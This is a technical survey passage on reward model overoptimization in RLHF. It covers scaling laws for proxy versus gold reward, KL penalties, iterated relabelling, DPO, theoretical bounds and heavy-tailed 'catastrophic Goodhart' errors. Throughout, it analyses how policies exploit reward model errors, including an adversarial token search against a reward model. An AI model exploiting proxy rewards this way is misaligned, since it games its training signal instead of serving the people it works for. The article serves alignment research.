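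Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same deterioration. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, where KL rises only with log n, whereas each training step builds on the one before. They conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour considerably while adding little KL. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit found safe for best-of-n is therefore of little use as a guide for PPO.

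### Size and data of the reward model

To test the effect of reward model size, the team held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the case in the table above, the team could use the same value of a for every reward model, while b fell as the reward model grew. These trends let the team predict the peak gold reward for each size of reward model.

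More data also raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimization, but a and b did not follow such a clear pattern. Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them achieved correspondingly little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. To check whether the small datasets failed only because they provided too few training updates, the team trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons. This barely lowered the test loss, from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), whereas a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

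Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to their setup, so the figure of 2,000 is not a general minimum.

They also suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or more data. Their best-of-n results at n = 1,000 weakly support this. If this were true in general, developers could judge a reward model by its test loss before training any policy on it. The three-response example, in which two equally accurate reward models led to opposite results, shows how this hypothesis can fail.

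### Policy size

The team compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy also drifted less in a given number of steps.

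Gao and colleagues connect this to the Bayesian interpretation of the objective, in which training updates a prior. A larger policy may start with a better prior and receive the same update. The result is preliminary because it comes from only two policy sizes, and both policies were far too weak to exploit a reward model deliberately.

### What the KL penalty did

OpenAI's 2020 experiment with summaries left open whether stopping a weakly penalised run early works as well as a stronger penalty. Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained with several values of beta and tracked gold reward and KL through each run.

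A training method's gold-KL frontier is the curve it traces of gold reward against KL divergence. Every value of beta gave the same frontier. With a higher beta, KL and gold reward levelled off sooner, at a point that the unpenalised run had already passed through. Changing beta therefore changed where on the frontier a run ended without raising the frontier, which is why "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares the penalty to early stopping.

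On this account, a penalty can still prevent gold reward from declining, however long the run continues, if it makes KL level off before the peak. But no value of beta gave a better policy than stopping the unpenalised run at the right moment. Early stopping also takes fewer runs to tune, because one run passes through every possible stopping point, while each beta needs its own run. Both methods require measuring gold reward to find the best stopping point or beta.

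At the same KL, however, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones. Theory explains this, because the exact solution q has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL, and the penalty pushes the policy towards q by discouraging drift that does not raise the proxy reward. Surprisingly, the additional proxy reward brought no measurable increase in gold reward. The penalty thus widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, and the team set beta to zero in all its other reinforcement learning experiments. The wider gap also shows that the penalised and early-stopped policies were different, whereas they were identical in the idealised three-response calculation.

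In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues guessed that the number of steps is responsible. A penalised run takes many more steps to reach a given KL, and something in those extra steps may exploit the reward model further. One reader argued that the equivalence has to break down for a good enough reward model, because as the proxy approaches the gold reward, more proxy reward at the same KL must mean more gold reward. Gao and colleagues replied that the advantage in proxy reward might come entirely from exploitation and disappear as reward models improve. An experiment with one size of reward model can't settle this, but repeating the sweep with a much stronger proxy could.

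They are less confident in this result than in the others in the paper. It held in other environments, but it failed with some hyperparameters. PPO also limits each round of updates, which acts as an implicit penalty and slows the drift from the starting policy. They could not explain why this implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one. Their runs with beta at zero were therefore still restrained, and the explicit penalty may have had little to add. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which used language-model judges, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also saw no improvement from the penalty and left it out by default.

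### What a and b may stand for

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant had divided such failures into four kinds, and Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret their coefficients.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with proxy reward p, the average gold reward is then

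p × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the error has a third of the gold reward's variance, a proxy reward of 2 means an average gold reward of 1.5. Selecting harder on the proxy loses a fixed share of the gain to error, but it never lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues associate this loss with the coefficient a, because it accounts for the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and the initial slope of the gold reward.

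Gold reward did fall in the experiments, so there must also be another cause, or the errors must have a different distribution. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline, and most of b, to extremal failure, in which optimization leads the policy to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The exploit in the three-response example is of this kind, because it hardly ever occurs until the policy has moved. On this interpretation, b falls as reward models get larger because larger models score unfamiliar responses more accurately.

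Causal and adversarial failure play a smaller part. In causal failure, a feature such as length correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, and the effect in these experiments would look much like that of regressional failure. Adversarial failure requires a policy that manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and cautioned that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

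The interpretation is plausible but imprecise. A larger reward model should also make fewer random errors and so raise the coefficient a, but a single value of a fitted all the reinforcement learning runs. When a reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that a subset of the regressional effects can be separated cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry."

### Relabelling in rounds

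If the decline comes from unfamiliar responses, collecting labels on those responses should help, which is why Anthropic's team kept retraining its reward models. The formula for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of the benefit.

Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model for each round. Gao and colleagues assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes

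(d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k))

and k rounds together give

R = d × (a − b·log d + b·log k)

The gain over a single round is b·d·log k. Relabelling affects only the term with b, so it should reduce extremal failure and leave regressional failure unchanged.

With a at 0.5, b at 0.20 and d at 10, a single round ends well past its peak, with a gold reward of 0.39. Four rounds would end at 3.17, over three times the best that one round can achieve. This gain looks too large because the formula assumes that every round starts afresh on the steep part of the curve. The fourth round therefore contributes as much as the first, as if the easy improvements never ran out. The formula also predicts unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds, because its slope is infinite at the start. Gao and colleagues say that the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, k.

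Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and then ran 6,000 PPO steps with a KL penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.0001. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

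In the first round, gold reward collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats of KL. When the policy restarted from the supervised model each round, gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round and the gold-KL frontier rose, although gains flattened after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained in every configuration. The flattening doesn't by itself contradict the formula, in which log k also grows by less each round, by 0.69 for the second, 0.41 for the third and 0.29 for the fourth.

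Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A proxy trained only on the latest round's comparisons had no more data than the first proxy but still did much better, which suggests that labels on the newer policy's responses help regardless of dataset size. Pooling also gives a larger dataset, about 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. Given the threshold that Gao and colleagues found, the extra data alone could matter a great deal for a reward model trained on so little. Averaging the proxies from different rounds did not beat using the latest one when the proxies had 70 million parameters, but at 160 million, combining them helped more and came close to pooling the data.

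The starting point of each round mattered as much. Gao and colleagues assumed that distances add up, which describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended. This worked worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. After overoptimizing again in the second round, such policies never got their average gold reward above zero in the third or fourth, even with newly trained reward models. Their outputs had lost so much variety that later rounds could do little to improve them. Training too long in an early round can therefore do damage that a better reward model won't undo later. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies led to steady improvement on average, but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. Relabelling therefore helped in these runs mainly by improving the reward model, which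 is equivalent to lowering b, and not by combining many short stretches of training.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the exact solution q. Solving that formula for the reward gives r(y) = beta × log(q(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, so any policy implies a reward function of its own. DPO puts this implied reward into the usual loss for reward models:

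−log σ( beta × [ log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] )

Training uses no sampling and no separate penalty. Beta sets how far the policy has to move to account for the comparisons. For a reward difference of 1, the bracketed term must reach 10 when beta is 0.1 but only 2 when beta is 0.5.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization even without a fixed reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logarithmic loss with a quadratic and a hinge loss. For each combination they tried seven values of beta. As the gold reward, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to the ones in the dataset.

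Win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With a low beta, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept growing. IPO was less prone to this than the other two methods. Each win rate is based on 256 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a single drop between two checkpoints could be noise. The overall pattern is more convincing because it is consistent across methods, model sizes and values of beta.

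Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact shape, and the peak positions calculated above depend on that shape.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost at once, and the largest model overoptimized much less. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so making it larger improves both, and Gao and colleagues had found that a larger reward model reduces overoptimization. The result therefore need not contradict the finding that policy size matters little.

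Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that don't fully determine the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy could give them 50% each, or 1% each and the remaining 98% to C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses. In a small artificial task where the team could list every sequence, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

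They also found that, among models of the same size, there was little or no relation between how accurately the implied reward ranked the comparisons and how well the policy wrote. Developers who use these methods can't rely on the training loss or the ranking accuracy to decide when to stop. They have to judge the policy's outputs at several points during training, including well before the end of the first pass through the data.

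## How much drift a given amount of preference data supports

Gao and colleagues left open how much drift a preference dataset of a given size supports. Aouad and colleagues derive a formula for this from a simplified model. They limit drift by capping the KL divergence at a budget K instead of subtracting a penalty proportional to it. In their model, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

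### A simplified model

In a simple model, there is a large stock of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Each response is available for a given prompt with probability p, so if p is 0.1, about a tenth of the stock is available for each prompt. If no response is available, the policy falls back on an action with gold reward μ.

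Annotators label M pairs of responses. Whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the gold rewards nor which responses will be admissible for later prompts. The reference policy picks among the admissible responses without any information about their rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. The trained policy can also use the labels, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy must not exceed K. The trained policy's gain is its average gold reward minus μ.

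Because the rewards are independent, labels carry no information about responses outside the labelled pairs. Real reward models generalise to new text, and in this model p must represent that ability. A higher p means the labelled responses are useful for more prompts.

### The limit from drift

The first bound follows from the Bayesian form of the training objective. With beta at 1 and any reward f, the objective equals log Z minus a KL divergence, where Z is the average of e^f under the reference policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so

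E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[e^f]

Let R be the gold reward of the chosen response and set f = t × (R − μ) for some positive number t. The reference policy ignores rewards, so under it the average of e^f is at most e^(t²s²/2), the value for a normal distribution. Inserting this and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + t·s²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where the bound becomes

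gain ≤ s × √(2K)

This argument doesn't depend on the labels, so the limit would hold even if training had access to every gold reward. It has the same square-root form as the curve for proxy reward in Anthropic's runs, but it limits gold reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved that such a limit holds for any training algorithm when the reward's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Moderately heavier tails add a term proportional to K to the limit, so reward can rise faster with drift.

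### The limit from data

M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. For every other response, the best estimate of the gold reward is still μ, so choosing one adds nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best admissible response among the labelled ones. Let B be the amount by which that response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then e^(tB) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the admissible labelled responses. There are at most 2pM of these on average, so

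E[e^(tB)] ≤ 1 + 2pM × e^(t²s²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²s²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, e^(t·E[B]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Choosing the best t again yields

gain ≤ s × √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Both limits apply at once, so the gain is at most s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The logarithm appears because the best of many normal draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above it. The data limit is generous, since it would hold even if the annotators had revealed the exact gold reward of every labelled response, so no method of fitting a reward model to the labels can exceed it.

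### A dataset that comes close

Aouad and colleagues also show that some datasets come close to the ceiling. They assume that there are at least √(2M) possible responses and that p√(2M) is at least 4, so a typical prompt admits several of the responses they compare. They take about √(2M) responses and label every pair among them, which takes no more than M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For a given prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the admissible ranked responses at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks the highest. Picking one response out of e^K costs at most K nats. The gain is at least

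c × s × √(min{K, log(p√(2M))})

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on K, M or p. As K and p√(2M) grow, the constant can be taken arbitrarily close to √2, its value in the upper bound.

The remaining difference is between log(2pM) and log(p√(2M)). For large M, the second is about half the first, so the two bounds on the gain differ by a factor of about √2, but the useful KL budget is uncertain by a factor of about two.

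Part of the gap may come from fixing the pairs in advance. With 20,000 comparisons, labellers could compare every pair among 200 responses. A sorting procedure that chose each pair based on earlier labels could rank about 2,000 responses with the same number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive labelling to future work.

### Setting the budget

In practice, the drift K should grow like log(pM). A hundredfold increase in comparisons supports about 4.6 (log 100) more nats of drift. The construction that labels every pair guarantees only half of that increase, 2.3 nats.

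If K is below log(pM), drift limits the gain, so more labels don't help unless K also rises. If K is above log(pM), the ceiling on the gain no longer rises, so further drift adds no gold reward and may expose the policy to errors in the proxy.

If proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the exact solution q has a KL divergence of 1/(2 × beta²), so a budget of K also implies beta = 1/√(2K). The table shows the result for p = 0.1.

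| Comparisons | Largest useful K, upper bound (nats) | Beta at that K | Ceiling on gain (multiples of s) | Largest useful K, every pair labelled (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 0.26 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 0.20 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 100,000,000 | 16.8 | 0.17 | 5.8 | 7.3 |

Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, raises the ceiling by only about a quarter and justifies lowering beta by only about a fifth.

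The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing one from scratch, because nobody can measure p for a real dataset. A developer who has found a good K by experiment could add 0.7 nats each time the dataset doubles.

The rule also does not apply directly to PPO, which uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward. By this rule, 100 nats would require around 10^43 comparisons, yet in several experiments PPO policies were still better than the initial policy after moving tens of nats away from it.

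### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best attainable gain depends on M. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The reference policy, a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts on coding, mathematics and other topics. The team divided the responses into 300 pairs per prompt and labelled each pair with the gold model.

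They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of n. The largest n corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They fitted a constant plus a multiple of some function of M to the results from ten dataset sizes. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, R-squared (the share of the variation that a fit explains) was as follows.

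| Function of M | R-squared |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it barely distinguishes log M from √(log M). Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is almost a straight line when plotted against log M, and the two never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. For this proxy, a paired test across prompts found no significant difference between them. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the test favoured √(log M), with adjusted p-values below 0.05. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, R-squared was 0.972.

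A larger dataset would help to show whether √(log M) or log M fits better. At 30 million comparisons, √(log M) predicts a further rise 59% as large as the one already measured, and log M predicts one 74% as large.

Even a perfect fit would be only partial evidence for the theory. The intercept and slope were free, so the fits test how the gain grows but not whether its size matches the prediction. They also test the height of the peak, whereas the budget rule concerns the KL divergence at which the peak occurs. Finally, the evaluation prompts were new, so none of the candidate responses had a label, and the theory taken literally would allow no gain. The proxies succeeded because they generalised, which the theory represents only through p.

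Some of the improvement across the sweep may come from more varied prompts or longer training of the reward model, rather than from more labels. The smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The team trained each proxy reward model for one pass in batches of 600 comparisons, so the number of updates also rose, from 1 to 500.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with an idealised form of KL-penalised training, reweighting the 8,192 responses to each prompt according to the formula for q. The fits were almost identical, with an R-squared of 0.991 for the smallest proxy. This suggests that the result is not specific to best-of-n. However, they did not train any policy by reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not capture how slowly real runs approach q or the large KL divergences they reach.

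The assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems to matter less. Gold scores for four prompts the team examined were all skewed towards low values, yet √(log M) still fitted well.

### Noisy labels

Human raters often disagree, so Aouad and colleagues extended the theory to labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The upper bound is unchanged because its proof does not require correct labels. The lower bound keeps its form, but its constant now depends on the size of the label noise relative to s. When every pair has a label, one can score each response by the share of its comparisons it wins, and independent errors average out as the number of comparisons grows.

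When random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, R-squared for √(log M) fell to between 0.947 and 0.963. For the smallest proxy, log M now fitted very slightly better than √(log M). Aouad and colleagues suggest that when labels are noisy, the predicted pattern becomes clear only with larger datasets.

Reversing a third of the labels creates about as much disagreement as there was between Anthropic's researchers and their raters, but the experiment reversed each label independently. More comparisons would not average out a mistake that raters share, such as when OpenAI's raters seemed to prefer copied sentences. The experiment could not reveal such a mistake because the same model labelled the pairs and scored the results.

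### Why gold reward can fall

The bounds cap the gain but do not imply that gold reward will ever decline. The proxy in the proofs is the average gold reward of a response given all the labels. This estimate is unbiased, so expected gold reward equals expected proxy reward for any policy that uses only the labels and the prompt, and raising K can never reduce either. In the proofs, a response without labels scores exactly μ, whereas a real reward model may mistakenly give it a very high score.

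This theory also assumes that the reference policy earns only the average reward of all possible responses, which is no better than following a meaningless proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a similar model but assume that the starting policy is much better than the result of optimizing an unrelated reward. That is more realistic for a language model, which starts out writing fluent text even though most strings of tokens are nonsense. They prove that, under their conditions, an agent with unlimited optimization power ends below a safety threshold unless the proxy contains a very large amount of information about the true reward. But with sufficiently limited optimization, even a proxy containing little information can improve on the starting policy.

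The errors of a reward model also grow as the policy drifts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between average proxy and gold reward by the product of two numbers. One is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution it was trained on. The other is

√(E[(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))²])

where the average is over that training distribution, taken here to be the reference policy's responses to the same prompts. More prompts or more sampled responses per prompt make the policy's objective easier to estimate, but they do not reduce this product.

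In the three-response example, the poorer reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.05, because the exploit is rare. The second number is 2.8 at beta 0.5 and 95 at beta 0.2, so the bound on the gap is 0.14 and 4.8 respectively. The actual gaps are 0.12 and 4.8.

For best-of-n, this growth leads to an optimal n. Selection can make a response at most n times as likely, so it can raise the mean squared error from ε² to at most n × ε², and the average error is then at most √(n × ε²). Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that in some cases the loss grows at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the possible loss rises from 0.1 at n = 100 to 1, the whole scale, at n = 10,000, while the KL divergence rises only from 3.6 to 8.2 nats. The possible loss grows exponentially with KL, while the upper bound on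 the gain grows as the square root of KL.

Their upper bound on the total loss is smallest when n is roughly proportional to ε^(−2/3). If ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, as standard bounds for linear reward models suggest, n can grow as the cube root of M. A hundredfold increase in comparisons would then support about 1.5 more nats of drift, compared with 4.6 under the rule of Aouad and colleagues. Both results have drift growing with the logarithm of M but differ on the multiplier, so the multiplier is less certain than the logarithmic form.

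Mroueh gets a falling curve by assuming that the proxy overestimates gold reward by an amount at least proportional to KL. If the policies trained on the two rewards drift equally far, his upper bound on gold reward has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with a term in √KL minus a term in KL. This explains the shape of the decline but not why the overestimation should grow at least in proportion to KL.

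### Labels in the right place

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, varied the number of labels in simulated robotics. Their planner samples possible sequences of actions and weights them by the exponential of a learned score, much as q reweights responses. On a drawer-opening task, the initial gain in true return per unit of √KL grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels. Below about 1,200 labels the gain was negative, so even a little optimization lowered the true return. On a plate-sliding task, 2,000 labels were still too few to make the gain positive.

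The number of labelled pairs alone was a poor guide to how much drift the data supported. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs for the drawer task, calling 55 of them ties and agreeing with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. Under strong optimization against the resulting reward model, the robot failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs. With the true order for every pair, including the 55 ties, it opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The planner needed to distinguish between close alternatives, which the researcher's labels had left unranked.

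Bakshi and Bose also used 250 of 500 labels on action sequences that the planner had produced. Under strong optimization, the true return rose from 504 to 834, a gain about three quarters as large as the one from using 2,000 labels collected in advance.

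## When no penalty strength is enough: rare, extreme reward errors

The limits on reward in the previous section assume that extreme scores are very rare. If they are only moderately rare, a policy can raise its average proxy reward without limit while adding almost no KL divergence, and no value of beta prevents this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this and then looked for such scores in two open reward models.

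### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into two parts:

proxy reward = gold reward + error

The results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. Formally, e^(s·t) × P(error > t) grows without limit for every positive s. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. An error with a tail probability of t^(−2) is heavy-tailed, and it exceeds 100 with a probability of one in 10,000. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), that probability is about 4 × 10^(−44).

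To exploit a heavy tail, take the responses whose error exceeds t, which the reference policy produces with some small probability p. Let the new policy produce them with probability c/t, and scale down all other responses evenly. Since each of the boosted responses has an error of at least t, the average proxy reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is

KL = (c/t) × log( (c/t) / p ) + (1 − c/t) × log( (1 − c/t) / (1 − p) )

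The table gives the cost of gaining at least about 10 points in this way.

| Size of error, t | Share of responses boosted to | KL if p = t^(−2) (nats) | KL if p = e^(−t) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the logarithm in the first term grows slowly, while the factor c/t in front of it shrinks quickly. Even with a beta of 100, the penalty for the last row would be only 0.015 points. With the exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and cancels the shrinking factor. Other ways to gain 10 points from an exponential tail require less KL divergence, but the minimum is still 7.6 nats, and for normally distributed scores with variance 1 it is 50.

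The exact solution q also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising sum, Z, is the reference policy's average of e^(r/beta), which is infinite at every beta for such a reward. No optimal policy exists, because for every policy there is another with a higher penalised reward. For the exponential tail, Z is finite only if beta is above 1, and for a normal distribution it is finite at every beta.

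### The theorem for language models

Kwa and colleagues extend the argument to policies that generate text one token at a time. Suppose the reference policy's responses have a heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite average. Then for any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. To prove this, they reweight whole responses as above and then derive the next-token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. These probabilities always exist because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

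If the gold reward is light-tailed, it can rise only negligibly when the KL divergence is near zero. The policy can therefore earn an enormous proxy reward while its gold reward is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, but despite the name, the gold reward need not fall. Nearly all of the policy's responses are the same as before training.

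A KL budget does not solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues argue that a policy at its KL limit can keep gaining proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, and that it will give up quality to do so. They base this on a toy model, not a proof. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a budget on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios, rules out unlimited gains for some heavy-tailed rewards. Its theorem does not cover tails as heavy as t^(−2).

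### When the errors are light-tailed and independent

A contrasting theorem covers errors that are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed gold reward. As beta approaches zero, the optimal policy's gold reward then rises without limit. The formula for q shows why. It multiplies each response's probability by

e^((gold + error)/beta) = e^(gold/beta) × e^(error/beta)

so gold reward and error stay independent, and the gold reward is exactly what training on the gold reward itself would have produced at the same beta. If both parts are normal with variance 1, each averages 1/beta under the optimal policy, and the KL divergence is 1/beta². Lowering beta from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the gold reward from 2 to 10 and the KL divergence from 4 to 100 nats. Strictly, the theorem needs tails lighter than exponential, since otherwise Z is infinite at small betas.

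Gold reward fell in the 2022 scaling-law experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that reward error and response quality are not independent in practice, because whatever makes a reward model greatly overrate a response also tends to make the response worse. They also consider it possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

The independence assumption is hard to weaken. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, gold reward is normal with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of gold reward, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet about one response in a thousand scores above 6 because of noise, while only one in a billion has a gold reward that high. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields mediocre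 responses. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the gold reward as 0. It is actually 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, but the responses are still mediocre.

### Looking for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama result is more relevant, because nobody would use a random-token generator as a reference policy.

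We can learn little from these samples about events much rarer than one in 16,000. An exploit with a probability of one in 10,000, like the one in the three-response example, would be missing from about one in five sets of 16,000 texts. One with a probability of one in a million would almost always be missing, although a training run with 2 million samples, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, would probably include it. The scores also measure the whole proxy reward rather than the error alone. A light-tailed total normally implies light-tailed errors, but heavy tails in the gold reward and the error could cancel out in the total.

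To probe the far tail, Kwa and colleagues ran an adversarial search that repeatedly changes tokens to raise Starling's score. Its best text scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but had a log-probability under Llama of about −1,340, or −10 per token. For a policy that produces this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama,

KL ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats

and the average reward rises by only about 0.026. Restricting Llama to the top-scoring one in 630,000 of its own responses would use the same KL and gain far more, so a KL penalty easily deters this exploit. However, the search maximised the score without regard to probability. Catastrophic Goodhart requires text that scores extremely highly and is not too unlikely, and a search that drifts into gibberish could miss it. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

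### Bounded rewards and the limits of training

Even with heavy tails, training may not find the bad policies. In the last row of the table, the reference policy produces the extreme responses once in a trillion samples, so an ordinary run would never sample one to reinforce. At t = 1,000, they appear about once in a million samples. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL would both keep growing during training, which might allow gold reward to improve.

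A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If scores span a range R, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to R × √(KL/2), which shrinks to zero as KL does. Any reward model that scores texts of limited length is technically bounded, because there are finitely many such texts, but the bound has to be low to be useful. If errors with the t^(−2) tail were capped at 1,000, a policy could still gain 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats.

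A low bound on the proxy reward does not prevent ordinary reward hacking, either. In the three-response example, the proxy reward never exceeds 3, yet the gold reward falls to −2 at low betas. Clipping can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping a stock-trading agent's profits would remove its incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the clipping limits.

### Penalising the probability ratio itself

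KL divergence makes rare exploits cheap because it averages the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). Making a response a million times as likely adds only 13.8 to its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself over the policy's responses:

χ² = E[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] − 1

For the t^(−2) tail in the table, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 at both t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence falls from 0.08 to 0.00015. More generally, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

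gain in average proxy reward ≤ σ × √χ²

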